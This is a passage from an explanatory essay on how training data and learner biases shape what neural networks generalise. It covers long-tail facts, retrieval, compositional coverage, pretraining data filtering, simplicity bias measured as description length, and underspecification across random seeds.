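Another exception is that some of Udandarao and colleagues' plots dip slightly at the most common concepts. The number of examples in the collection also matters less than the number the model sees in training, which a developer can change. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped training pictures into clusters of similar content and drew from each cluster in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2.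 A cluster of a million pictures then supplies about four times as many as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many. On a test of 290 rare categories, accuracy was 46.5%, against 35.5% for a model that saw the same number of pictures from a fixed random sample. Accuracy on a standard test also rose, from 64.5% to 69.2%. In smaller trials, drawing equally from every cluster did slightly worse than using the power of 0.2.

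For facts that a model learns in fine-tuning, the way it already represents related knowledge may predict generalisation better than frequency does. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tests whether a simple linear formula can read the answers to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, from the pretrained model's internal activity. It reports that new relations built on readable ones carried over better to new cases. This correlation stayed between 0.77 and 0.91 after controlling for how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

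### What the errors look like

A model that lacks a fact usually gives an answer anyway. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the reasons. Each occurrence of a fact in training changes the weights a little, so a rare fact has little effect, and later updates from common text can overwrite it. Training also rewards likely text over true text. A model asked about an obscure person from 18th-century France can lower its expected loss by describing a peasant, because most French people at the time were peasants.

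This helps a forecaster predict which wrong answer a model will give, as well as how often it will be wrong. The wrong answer will probably be the common one for things of that kind, as it was for the ambiguous cooking pictures. Some errors also arise after training, when the model has learned the fact but gives it a low probability. Many systems discard unlikely words before choosing the next one, and they may discard a rare but correct name.

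### Why retrieval helps

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt. The model then has to extract the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it, and it learned to do this from the whole corpus, whatever the subject. One good document in the prompt can therefore replace thousands in the training data.

When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose most on rare questions. With the passage, models were even slightly less accurate on questions with more training documents, as people are. Passages found by an ordinary keyword search, which sometimes returns the wrong one, also helped most on rare questions.

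The search itself still worked slightly better for well-documented subjects. Retrieval also can't help with a fact that nobody has written down.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of individual facts. Ten choices with four options each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. No dataset will show them all, but a model often doesn't need to see them all.

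Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four coloured buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Sixteen tasks are enough to include every pairing of object with container, object with button, and container with button. One way to choose them is to take a single button for each object and container:

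| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | red | green | blue | yellow |
| Object 2 | green | blue | yellow | red |
| Object 3 | blue | yellow | red | green |
| Object 4 | yellow | red | green | blue |

The 16 training tasks form a grid in which every colour appears once in each row and once in each column, so each of the 48 possible pairs (row and column, row and colour, or column and colour) occurs exactly once. A robot trained on these 16 tasks succeeded 78.2% of the time on the 48 tasks it had never seen. A robot trained on all 64 tasks succeeded 78.6% of the time. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because each task got more demonstrations.

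Wang and colleagues trained another robot on only four tasks, which together used every object, container and button. It did well on those four but succeeded on only 0.4% of the others, so seeing each item once in training was not enough. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate on the others rose to 54.7%, much higher than that of a new robot trained on the same total number of demonstrations. The first robot had evidently learned most of the movements already but couldn't connect them to unfamiliar instructions.

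Training data that include every pair of parts are enough only if the right action doesn't depend on three or more parts at once. Suppose a lamp has three switches and lights when an odd number of them are on. The four settings with no switches on or exactly two on include every possible pair of switch positions, but the lamp is dark in all four, so a model trained only on them gets no example of the lamp lit.

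Wang and colleagues tested a milder kind of dependence. The robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second object's container, so the robot had to keep that one free when placing the first object. When the training set included fewer pairings of the first object with the second object's container, the robot succeeded less often on new tasks and put the first object into the second object's container more often. A developer therefore has to know which parts of a task jointly determine the right action in order to choose which combinations to collect.

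### Learning what can replace what

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. An earlier draft called it the coverage principle. Suppose a model must answer questions about the city where a person was born. Dante and Machiavelli were both born in Florence. If the training data give the same country and cathedral for both men's birthplace, the model has evidence that it can swap one name for the other. If the data also list the Arno as the river in Dante's birthplace, the model can give the same answer for Machiavelli.

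Two fragments of input are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and give the same output in all of them. The coverage of a dataset is the set of all inputs reachable from an observed input by swapping equivalent fragments. A learner that relies only on such swaps can't be expected to get anything right outside the coverage.

A single shared context is weak evidence that two inputs are interchangeable. Raphael was born in Italy, like Dante, but in Urbino, so a model that treats them as equivalent because the country matches will name the wrong river for Raphael's birthplace. Chang and colleagues trained small language models on artificial two-step tasks with 50 symbols and random rules. Accuracy on new inputs inside the coverage rose with k, the number of shared contexts supporting each swap. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate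 for guessing, however long the training lasted.

They also worked out that the number of training examples such a learner needs must grow roughly as n raised to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, where n is the number of symbols. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the necessary examples by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The exponent was the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. A larger model therefore doesn't make up for missing combinations, though it partly makes up for rare facts.

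This method does not work well for some tasks, even with plentiful data. Suppose the question is how old a person was when their native city finished a certain bridge. The answer depends directly on the person as well as on the city, so Dante and Machiavelli are no longer interchangeable, even though both were born in Florence. On an artificial task with this structure, the models still made errors after training on nearly all the combinations.

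### New sequences and new functions

A model may also have to carry out familiar operations in a new order. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on sequences absent from training. Some models learned to give only the final answer, while others learned to write the result of each operation first.

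The models that gave only final answers appeared to do well on some tests, but many of the test sequences were equivalent to ones in the training data. For example, sorting a word and then keeping its vowels gives the same result as keeping its vowels and then sorting them. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition-equivalent. As they increased the share of test sequences with an equivalent in the training data from none to all, accuracy rose from about zero to roughly 80%. When the operations were random lookup tables and no two sequences were equivalent, these models scored exactly 0%, while the models that wrote out each step were nearly perfect.

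Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, meaning how well the training data cover the positions and neighbouring operations that each operation will have in the test. Both kinds of model got worse when an operation rarely came first in training but often came first in the test, so writing out the steps didn't remove the need for coverage.

A larger model, Llama 3-8B, behaved similarly on real programs. It got much better at predicting a program's output when its fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same function, and only slightly better otherwise. The researchers couldn't control the structure of these programs, so the shared function may not be the only cause of the improvement. Still, anyone testing a model on unseen combinations should check whether the training data contain the same function in another form.

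Coverage doesn't fully determine which combinations of concepts a model gets wrong. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes 75 models trained on the same data from different random starting points. A score based on a model's own internal representation of the concepts predicted its failures better than one based on another model's representation. Counts from the data can show which combinations are risky, but finding the actual failures requires testing the trained model.

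### Repairing weak grammar with a few examples

Researchers can test more cleanly whether missing examples cause an error when they study grammar, because they can write new sentences with a chosen structure. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on 100 million tokens of web text. They tested whether it gave higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "It's herself that Ann criticised" and "It's herself that criticised Ann". The model scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing, on nine of the 67 patterns tested.

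For each of the nine, they replaced 1% of the training text with synthetic documents that included about 3,000 sentences with the pattern, and trained again. They also tried smaller amounts. Five of the nine show the range of results, as percentages of pairs correct:

| Pattern | No added text | 0.01% (about 30 sentences) | 0.1% | 1% (about 3,000 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's herself that …" | 37.2 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
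| Position of "only" in sentences with "ever" | 20.9 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| "What" or "that" across a long clause | 23.8 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| "Themselves" with another noun in between | 49.0 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

Eight of the nine patterns improved, though two of them were still below 50%. For the "herself" pattern, about 30 sentences produced most of the gain, and the small model scored higher than Llama-3 70B, which got 49.6% after training on over 15 trillion tokens. Despite its size, the general web text evidently contained too little relevant evidence. Adding the same amount of synthetic text that didn't target any particular pattern didn't produce these gains.

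The pattern that didn't improve involves sentences like "The women who admired Tom defended themselves", where a model that relies on the nearest noun will prefer "himself". Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the nearby noun misleads the model and that the model might need many more examples. They didn't try more than 1%, or another kind of model, so the cause could be either the data or the model.

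A model may also handle a pattern with common words but fail on it with rare ones. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), average accuracy across seven models on one test of passive sentences fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with very rare ones. On a pattern with "there" as the subject, it rose slightly, from 86.0% to 88.6%. The effect of rare words can also depend on how the models are tested. When six models were asked directly whether a sentence was acceptable, accuracy on the "there" pattern fell from 88.5% to 76.1%.

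### Removing a subject on purpose

The reverse experiment is to train a model without certain documents. If it lacks an ability that an otherwise similar model trained with them has, the ability probably came from those documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing text related to certain hazardous areas of biology from the training data. Their stricter filter looked only for keywords and removed 8% to 9% of documents, many of them presumably harmless. On questions about the removed subject, the resulting models scored about as well as guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning didn't noticeably fall.

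The filtered models still performed well when the researchers put a passage with the answer in the prompt. So filtering had removed the facts, but the models had learned from other text how to read a scientific passage and answer questions about it. Retrieval relies on the same ability, since it puts the facts in the prompt for the model to use.

Knowledge of the subject also stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, using about 300 million tokens. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model stopped working more than ten times sooner, which suggests that they had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

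A model can score well on a test without knowing the subject, so a good score does not rule out a gap in its knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did a similar experiment with medicine, but filtered out individual medical tokens rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had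 more effect on larger models.

The difference suggests that a model can learn a lot from a few scattered examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. A subject may therefore seem to be missing from a corpus when it isn't, and a model that appears to generalise beyond its data may have learned from a few overlooked sentences.

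These results concern facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on precise knowledge. We would therefore need separate evidence that filtering text about AI changes how a model behaves.

### Can a model go beyond its data?

The robot that succeeded at 48 unseen tasks shows that a model can do more than repeat its examples. Some critics say that models can only interpolate between examples they have seen. This criticism is more serious if it means that models can only swap parts that the data have shown to be interchangeable. That describes Chang and colleagues' models, and Pruthi and colleagues' models that gave only final answers.

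But Chang and colleagues used random rules so that only swapping could help. Pruthi and colleagues' models that wrote out each step succeeded even when the training data contained no equivalent sequence. Chang and colleagues name two other ways to generalise. A learner can use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or it can learn an operation in one position and reuse it in another. Ordinary language, mathematics and programming offer many chances to do both.

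The critics have a harder time explaining the AI proofs of 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture was a major open question about how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. Nobody had found this proof before, so no corpus could have contained it. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

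In one sense the proof still combines familiar parts, since every step of a formal proof follows a known rule. The difficulty is finding the right sequence among an enormous number of wrong ones. Long reasoning helps because the model writes down intermediate results and can read them later, so each step becomes a small problem of a familiar kind. In Chang and colleagues' three-step task, the data needed grew as a power of the number of symbols, and training models to write the intermediate results reduced the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76. Doubling the number of symbols then required about 3.4 times as many examples instead of 6 times.

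Long chains of reasoning are fragile, though. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step argument is entirely right 37% of the time. At 90% per step, it is right about once in 38,000 attempts.

A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if a reliable checker can identify its correct attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, which the checker will find. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful kind of reasoning more likely in later attempts. Readers can't tell from the finished proofs how much came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or search at the time of use.

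The checker adds information the corpus lacks about whether a new attempt is correct. In the mushroom example, the 12 labels didn't determine the labels of the other four mushrooms, so only the expert could supply them. A proof checker can fill the expert's role at any time, for any attempt the model makes. Models have therefore gone beyond their data if "data" means text that people wrote. The claim that they can't could still be true if "data" also includes the model's own checked attempts, in the broad sense that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use, but it would then rule out very little.

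Checkers can verify proofs, many programs and games, but not most facts about the world. A model can't work out a birthplace or the result of an experiment by reasoning. It needs a document that states the fact, or someone has to find it out.

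## How a learner chooses among rules that fit the same data

Several rules may fit the same data, even when there is plenty of it. For example, cow shape and grass may both identify the cows in a set of photographs. Which rule a neural network learns depends largely on simplicity bias, its tendency to learn rules that are simple for it to represent. The size and make-up of the dataset also matter, because a more complex rule can become the better choice as evidence accumulates.

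### Evidence for simplicity bias

Networks can generalise even when they are able to memorise their training data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training pictures random labels. Standard networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. The same networks classified new pictures well when trained on the correct labels. They could have memorised the correct labels too, so something in their design or training favoured a more general rule. In Turney's terms, this is a preferential bias, because it didn't stop the networks from fitting labels that had no pattern.

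*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) gives a cleaner example using parity, the type of rule that controlled the three-switch lamp. Each input was a string of 16 bits, and the answer depended on whether an odd number of eight particular bits were on. The networks had to learn which eight. Two small networks of different designs learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Counting as we did for the mushrooms, at least 2 to the power 57,000 rules fitted those examples.

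The preference for simple functions exists even before training. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, repeatedly set the weights of a small network at random and recorded which yes/no function it computed. The probability of getting a function f was roughly proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length in bits of f's compressed description. A function with a description ten bits shorter therefore appeared about 1,000 times as often.

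Training can strengthen the preference for simple rules. Among the earlier results Paren surveys, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found that networks first learn something close to a linear rule and then add complexity. Shah and colleagues (2020) found that networks can rely on the simplest cue alone, even when another cue predicts the labels better, and that this can hurt generalisation. The preference isn't universal, since Teney and colleagues (2025) built networks that favour complex functions by changing their activation functions, the curves that determine each unit's output.

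### Measuring the cost of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. Suppose two people have the same photographs of cows and goats, but only one has the labels, which she must send to the other. She could list the labels, which takes one bit each if the two animals are equally common. She could also send a rule for recognising cows, followed by the labels in a code based on the rule's predictions. A label to which the rule gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at a probability of 50% but only about 0.15 bits at 90%.

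The expected length of the whole message is

L + N·(H + D)

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. H is the uncertainty about each label that remains even with the best possible predictions. D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule needs compared with those predictions. Formally, D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's. H is the same for every rule, so the shortest message for N examples comes from the rule with the smallest L + N·D.

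Marty and colleagues propose that neural networks behave approximately as if they minimised this sum. A complex rule has a higher L, which the sender pays once, but it may save a little on every example. To find the dataset size at which two rules cost the same, set their totals equal:

L₁ + N·D₁ = L₂ + N·D₂

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

If rule 2 is more complex but predicts better, rule 1 is cheaper below this N and rule 2 is cheaper above it.

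### A worked example

Suppose the photographs come from a few dozen farms, and a network could learn three rules. The shortcut looks only at the ground. The robust rule looks at the animal's shape, but it is sometimes unsure when the animal is blurred or half hidden. The environment rule also recognises each farm from its background and uses what it has learned about the animals there. It does best on these farms but may fail on new ones. All the numbers here are invented:

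| Rule | Bits to describe it | Excess bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 100,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 200 | 0.25 | 450 | 25,200 | 250,200 |
| Robust rule | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 7,000 | 52,000 |
| Environment rule | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The robust rule's total drops below the shortcut's at (2,000 − 200) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 9,000 examples. The environment rule's total drops below the robust rule's at (20,000 − 2,000) / (0.05 − 0) = 360,000 examples. The robust rule therefore has the lowest total of the three between 9,000 and 360,000 examples, a range Marty and colleagues call the robustness window.

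More data can therefore help at first and do harm later. An increase from 5,000 photographs to 20,000 would lead the network to rely on the animal instead of the ground, but an increase from 200,000 to 500,000 would lead it to use cues from the farms as well. Its accuracy on new photographs from the same farms would rise, so an ordinary held-out test would show an improvement even if the network did worse elsewhere.

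The kind of data matters as well as the amount. If the best predictions are always right, an excess of 0.25 bits is what the shortcut costs when the ground is misleading in one photograph out of 24:

(1/24)·log₂ 24 + (23/24)·log₂(24/23) ≈ 0.25

Suppose the developer collects more cows on sand and goats on grass, until the ground is misleading in one photograph out of six. The same formula then gives an excess of about 0.65 bits. If the other bit counts don't change, the robust rule starts to need fewer total bits than the shortcut at 1,800 / 0.60 = 3,000 examples instead of 9,000. The developer needs a third as many photographs, though they include 500 counterexamples instead of the 375 in the original 9,000.

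Counterexamples to the ground cue don't affect the upper end of the window, because the environment rule doesn't rely on that cue. Photographs from more farms could raise the upper end by making the farms harder to memorise. If the environment rule took 38,000 bits to describe, the robust rule would still need the fewest bits in total up to 720,000 examples. With only two farms, the environment rule might take as few as 2,300 bits to describe. It would then overtake the shortcut at 8,400 examples, before the robust rule could, and the robust rule would never need the fewest bits in total, however much data was added.

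Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because a pretrained network has already learned part of what a complex rule needs. If pretraining reduced the number of bits needed to describe the robust rule from 2,000 to 500, the learner would switch from the shortcut to that rule at 1,500 examples. But pretraining could also make farms easier to recognise, which would lower the upper end of the window.

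### The coloured-digit test

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues estimated L for real networks from how quickly the networks learn. Suppose the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way after each label. The receiver ends up with the trained network, although the sender never sent it. The message is longer than it would have been if both had started with the trained network, and the extra bits are the number needed to convey the rule. For example, if each of the first 100 labels takes 0.9 bits more than it would with the trained network, and each of the next 200 takes 0.4 bits more, the rule takes 90 + 80 = 170 bits.

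The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version, three quarters of the pictures showed low digits in green and high digits in red, and the other quarter reversed the colours. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, but shape is harder to learn than colour.

In another version, the two colour codes were equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels at random, so shape alone could predict only 85% of them. Each picture had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels showing one of the 50 patterns assigned to its colour code. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which colour code applied and predict every label, including the reversed ones. This would not help it with pictures that had unfamiliar watermarks.

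Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative, and used the results to calculate the dataset sizes at which a network should switch from one rule to another. They then trained new networks on the full data at many sizes. To find out which cue each network used, they shuffled each cue among the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell.

The networks moved from colour to shape, and from shape to watermark, at about the predicted dataset sizes. Across all the settings, the correlation between predicted and actual switching points was 0.976, and the actual points were close to the predicted ones. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was a less reliable cue. In the watermark version, reliance on shape was greatest at intermediate dataset sizes and fell as the data grew, so there was an upper limit to the dataset sizes that favoured the robust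 rule. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicted, because networks near a threshold used both cues.

A simple rule is defined here as one that a network learns quickly, and the prediction is that networks will learn simple rules first. This is not circular, because learning speed was measured for each cue on its own, whereas the prediction was about which cue a network would use when several were available. The prediction could have been wrong, for instance if learning one cue had blocked the others however much data there was.

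### Short rules that fail on longer problems

The compression account also explains why a model may fail to learn a rule it can represent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data contain every string of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings fits the data perfectly and may be shorter than the general rule, but it rejects 000111.

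Yang and colleagues tested this idea on nested arithmetic problems. One small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) read all the working so far at each step. A second, of the same design, read only the subproblem it was solving, then passed the answer back. Both were nearly perfect on new problems whose working was within the length limit used in training. When the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit, the model that read everything solved 24.5% of problems and the other solved 99.3%. At more than five times the limit, they solved 9.7% and 76.4%.

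The model that read everything could in principle have learned the better rule, since Yang and colleagues prove that such a transformer can imitate the restricted one with only a constant factor more weights. They argue that it instead learned shorter rules based on irrelevant text, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the answer in training. The length of the working was also unfamiliar, which could have lowered accuracy by itself, so the drop does not prove their explanation.

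Instead of collecting counterexamples, a developer can restrict what a model reads. The model cannot use a rule that depends on hidden text, so the restriction replaces a preferential bias with an exclusive one. But the developer must know which text is irrelevant, which is easier in arithmetic than in ordinary language.

### When training doesn't find the cheapest rule

Marty and colleagues' idealised learner always finds the rule that minimises its overall objective. A real network has to reach that rule through many small changes to its weights, and training may end before it does. Paren compared a multilayer perceptron (a basic network that receives the whole input at once) with a small transformer on parity rules of different lengths. The perceptron could reliably learn the rule for inputs of up to 16 bits with 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits with 80,000.

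The transformer behaved differently when the number of training steps was fixed. These are its results on 18-bit inputs, where guessing scores 50%:

| Training examples | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the answers. With 80,000, it learned nothing because it saw each example too few times. When Paren increased the training steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the rule perfectly from 80,000 examples. A developer whose model gets worse with more data should therefore check its accuracy on the training examples. In the worked example, a network that switched to the environment rule would do better on the training examples, whereas Paren's undertrained transformer did worse.

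When some labels were wrong, the perceptron tended to memorise them, while the transformer was better at finding the underlying rule. But the transformer had more trouble with long parity rules, even when all the labels were correct. In another test, the data contained five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, and one hard cue that was always right. With unlimited fresh examples, the perceptron got better at using the hard cue, but the transformer often did worse than with 8,000 examples. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate, so the difference in design alone may not explain these results.

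*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies errors in the inputs instead of the labels. LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, generally failed to learn yes/no functions from such data, while transformers learned only some of them. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to a tendency to learn low-sensitivity functions, whose answers rarely change when one input bit changes. Parity is an extreme case of high sensitivity, since changing any relevant bit changes the answer. So how hard a rule is to learn depends on the learner, and a threshold measured on one kind of network may be wrong for another.

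### How much of the starting state survives training

Mingard and colleagues found a preference for simple functions in networks with random weights, but training might erase that preference. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks from starting weights of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With plain gradient descent in small steps, every network classified at least 99.5% of its training pictures correctly, but accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this spread.

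Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, reduced the spread from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3. A standard training recipe eliminated the spread and reached 94.2% accuracy. It used larger steps, altered copies of the pictures, and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

The effect of weight decay depends on its strength λ multiplied by the sum of all the step sizes. If nothing else changed the weights, they would shrink to about e^(−λ × sum) of their original size. In one set of runs, this product was 0.94, which would leave 39%, and the spread was still 17.4 points. When the product was 4.7, which would leave about 1%, the spread was below one point.

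Das and colleagues conclude that the bias that matters in practice comes from the whole training procedure. Their experiments support this for the size of the starting weights. They did not measure how simple the final rules were, so training may erase the effect of the starting size and still favour simple rules.

### Disagreements about what "simple" means

Paren lists several of the many ways researchers have measured a rule's simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, the number of weights a network needs to learn the rule, and the length of a program for it. He expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe the rule.

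Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) provide some evidence against this in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They altered CLIP models to try to make them simpler. An existing measure, based on how smoothly the output changes as one picture blends into another, hardly changed, staying between 0.31 and 0.32 in one model. Their own measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to broad patterns with its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The best strength of the bias towards simplicity also varied with the task. Simpler models did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, while more complex ones better resisted tiny changes designed to fool them.

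A more basic objection is that simplicity depends on the language of description. In a language with a short word for "cow shape" but only a long definition for "grass", the robust rule could take 200 bits to describe and the shortcut 2,000, so the robust rule would be simpler. Sterkenburg points out that every method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so every learner is biased towards simplicity in some language. Saying that networks prefer simple rules is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the language.

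Counting adjustable numbers doesn't avoid the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α, but can match any pattern of yes/no labels on any number of suitably placed points.

Marty and colleagues' method largely avoids this objection because it measures how difficult a rule is for a particular learner. This makes the claim testable, but the difficulty depends on the learner as well as the data, so a developer who changes the network or the training procedure has to measure it again.

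Even with a fixed language, it isn't obvious why simple rules should generalise. Yang and colleagues use a standard theorem that seems to give a reason. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all n training examples, and that rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

(L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 2,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.4%. The theorem holds for any language chosen before seeing the data, but it is useful only if a rule that fits the data is short in that language. The theorem gives no reason to expect that.

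Writing about a related family of results, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling a network's preference "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a general principle of method. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real labels are highly compressible supports the assumption, but only for particular datasets. The theorem also applies only in-distribution. The grass rule and the shape rule may both have good guarantees for more photographs from the same farms, but neither guarantee covers a photograph of a cow on a beach.

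### From digits to language models

The evidence for the dataset-size thresholds comes from networks with two hidden layers and pictures 32 pixels wide. Marty and colleagues kept the task this small because each estimate in their method requires training many networks from scratch, which would be far too expensive for a large language model. They also assumed that each rule uses separate cues, whereas the cues in ordinary text overlap and a language model can combine many of them. The general prediction that counterexamples and larger datasets can change which rule a network learns may well hold for language models, but calculating a threshold for them, such as 9,000 examples, is unlikely to be feasible.

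A related quantity is easier to measure during fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

EDL = (bits needed for the training labels on the first pass) − n × (bits per new example for the final model)

Suppose 1,000 examples take 600 bits in total to encode as the model first encounters them, and the fine-tuned model needs 0.2 bits for each new example. The excess description length is then 600 − (1,000 × 0.2) = 400 bits. This estimates how much the model has learned that helps it predict new examples. If the labels are random, the figure is close to zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new ones. The calculation needs only the records of one training run and a test set.

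Donoway and colleagues' measure is meant to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a new ability from fine-tuning that brings out one the model already has. An existing ability may need only a few examples to appear, even if it would be very complex for an untrained network to learn. This is another reason not to apply the digit networks' figures to a pretrained model. Their paper develops the measure through proofs and toy models, and refers to a companion paper for experimental results. The measure shows how much a model has learned but not which rule it has learned, so a developer still has to test the model on inputs where the possible rules give different answers.

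## Testing whether the data or the learner causes a behaviour

A developer can test whether a behaviour comes from the training data or the learner by changing one and holding the other fixed. The test needs inputs on which the rules the model might have learned give different answers. Retraining on the same data with another random seed, architecture or optimiser then shows how much the behaviour depends on the learner, while retraining the same learner on other data shows how much it depends on the data. If the data matter, the developer still has to find the examples responsible.

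### Finding inputs on which the rules disagree

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give the right answer here. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which English uses, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data and the ordinary held-out test fits both rules.

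The linear rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule turns it into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On a test made up only of statements for which the two rules produce different questions, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

Real tasks rarely have two such clear-cut rules, so developers use broader stress tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) sorts these tests by design. A stratified test reports accuracy separately for each group of inputs, such as each skin type. A shifted test changes all the inputs in a specified way, for instance by blurring them or using a new camera. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and records whether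 the output changes. Contrastive tests give the most direct evidence about which rule a model uses, because accuracy on blurred pictures can fall for many reasons.

### Changing only the seed

The random seed usually determines a training run's starting weights and the order of its examples. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that score similarly on held-out data but behave differently in use.

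The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. The values β = 0.5 and D = 4 give a growth rate of 0.25, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 10. But the height of the peak depends on the product βD, which is 2 when D = 4 and 3.5 when D = 10. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected if D = 4 and about 36% if D = 10. A program that fits the early data perfectly could forecast either peak, depending on its starting guess for D.

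Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on about 300 million pictures, 30 times from the same checkpoint. The table gives average accuracy on several tests, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

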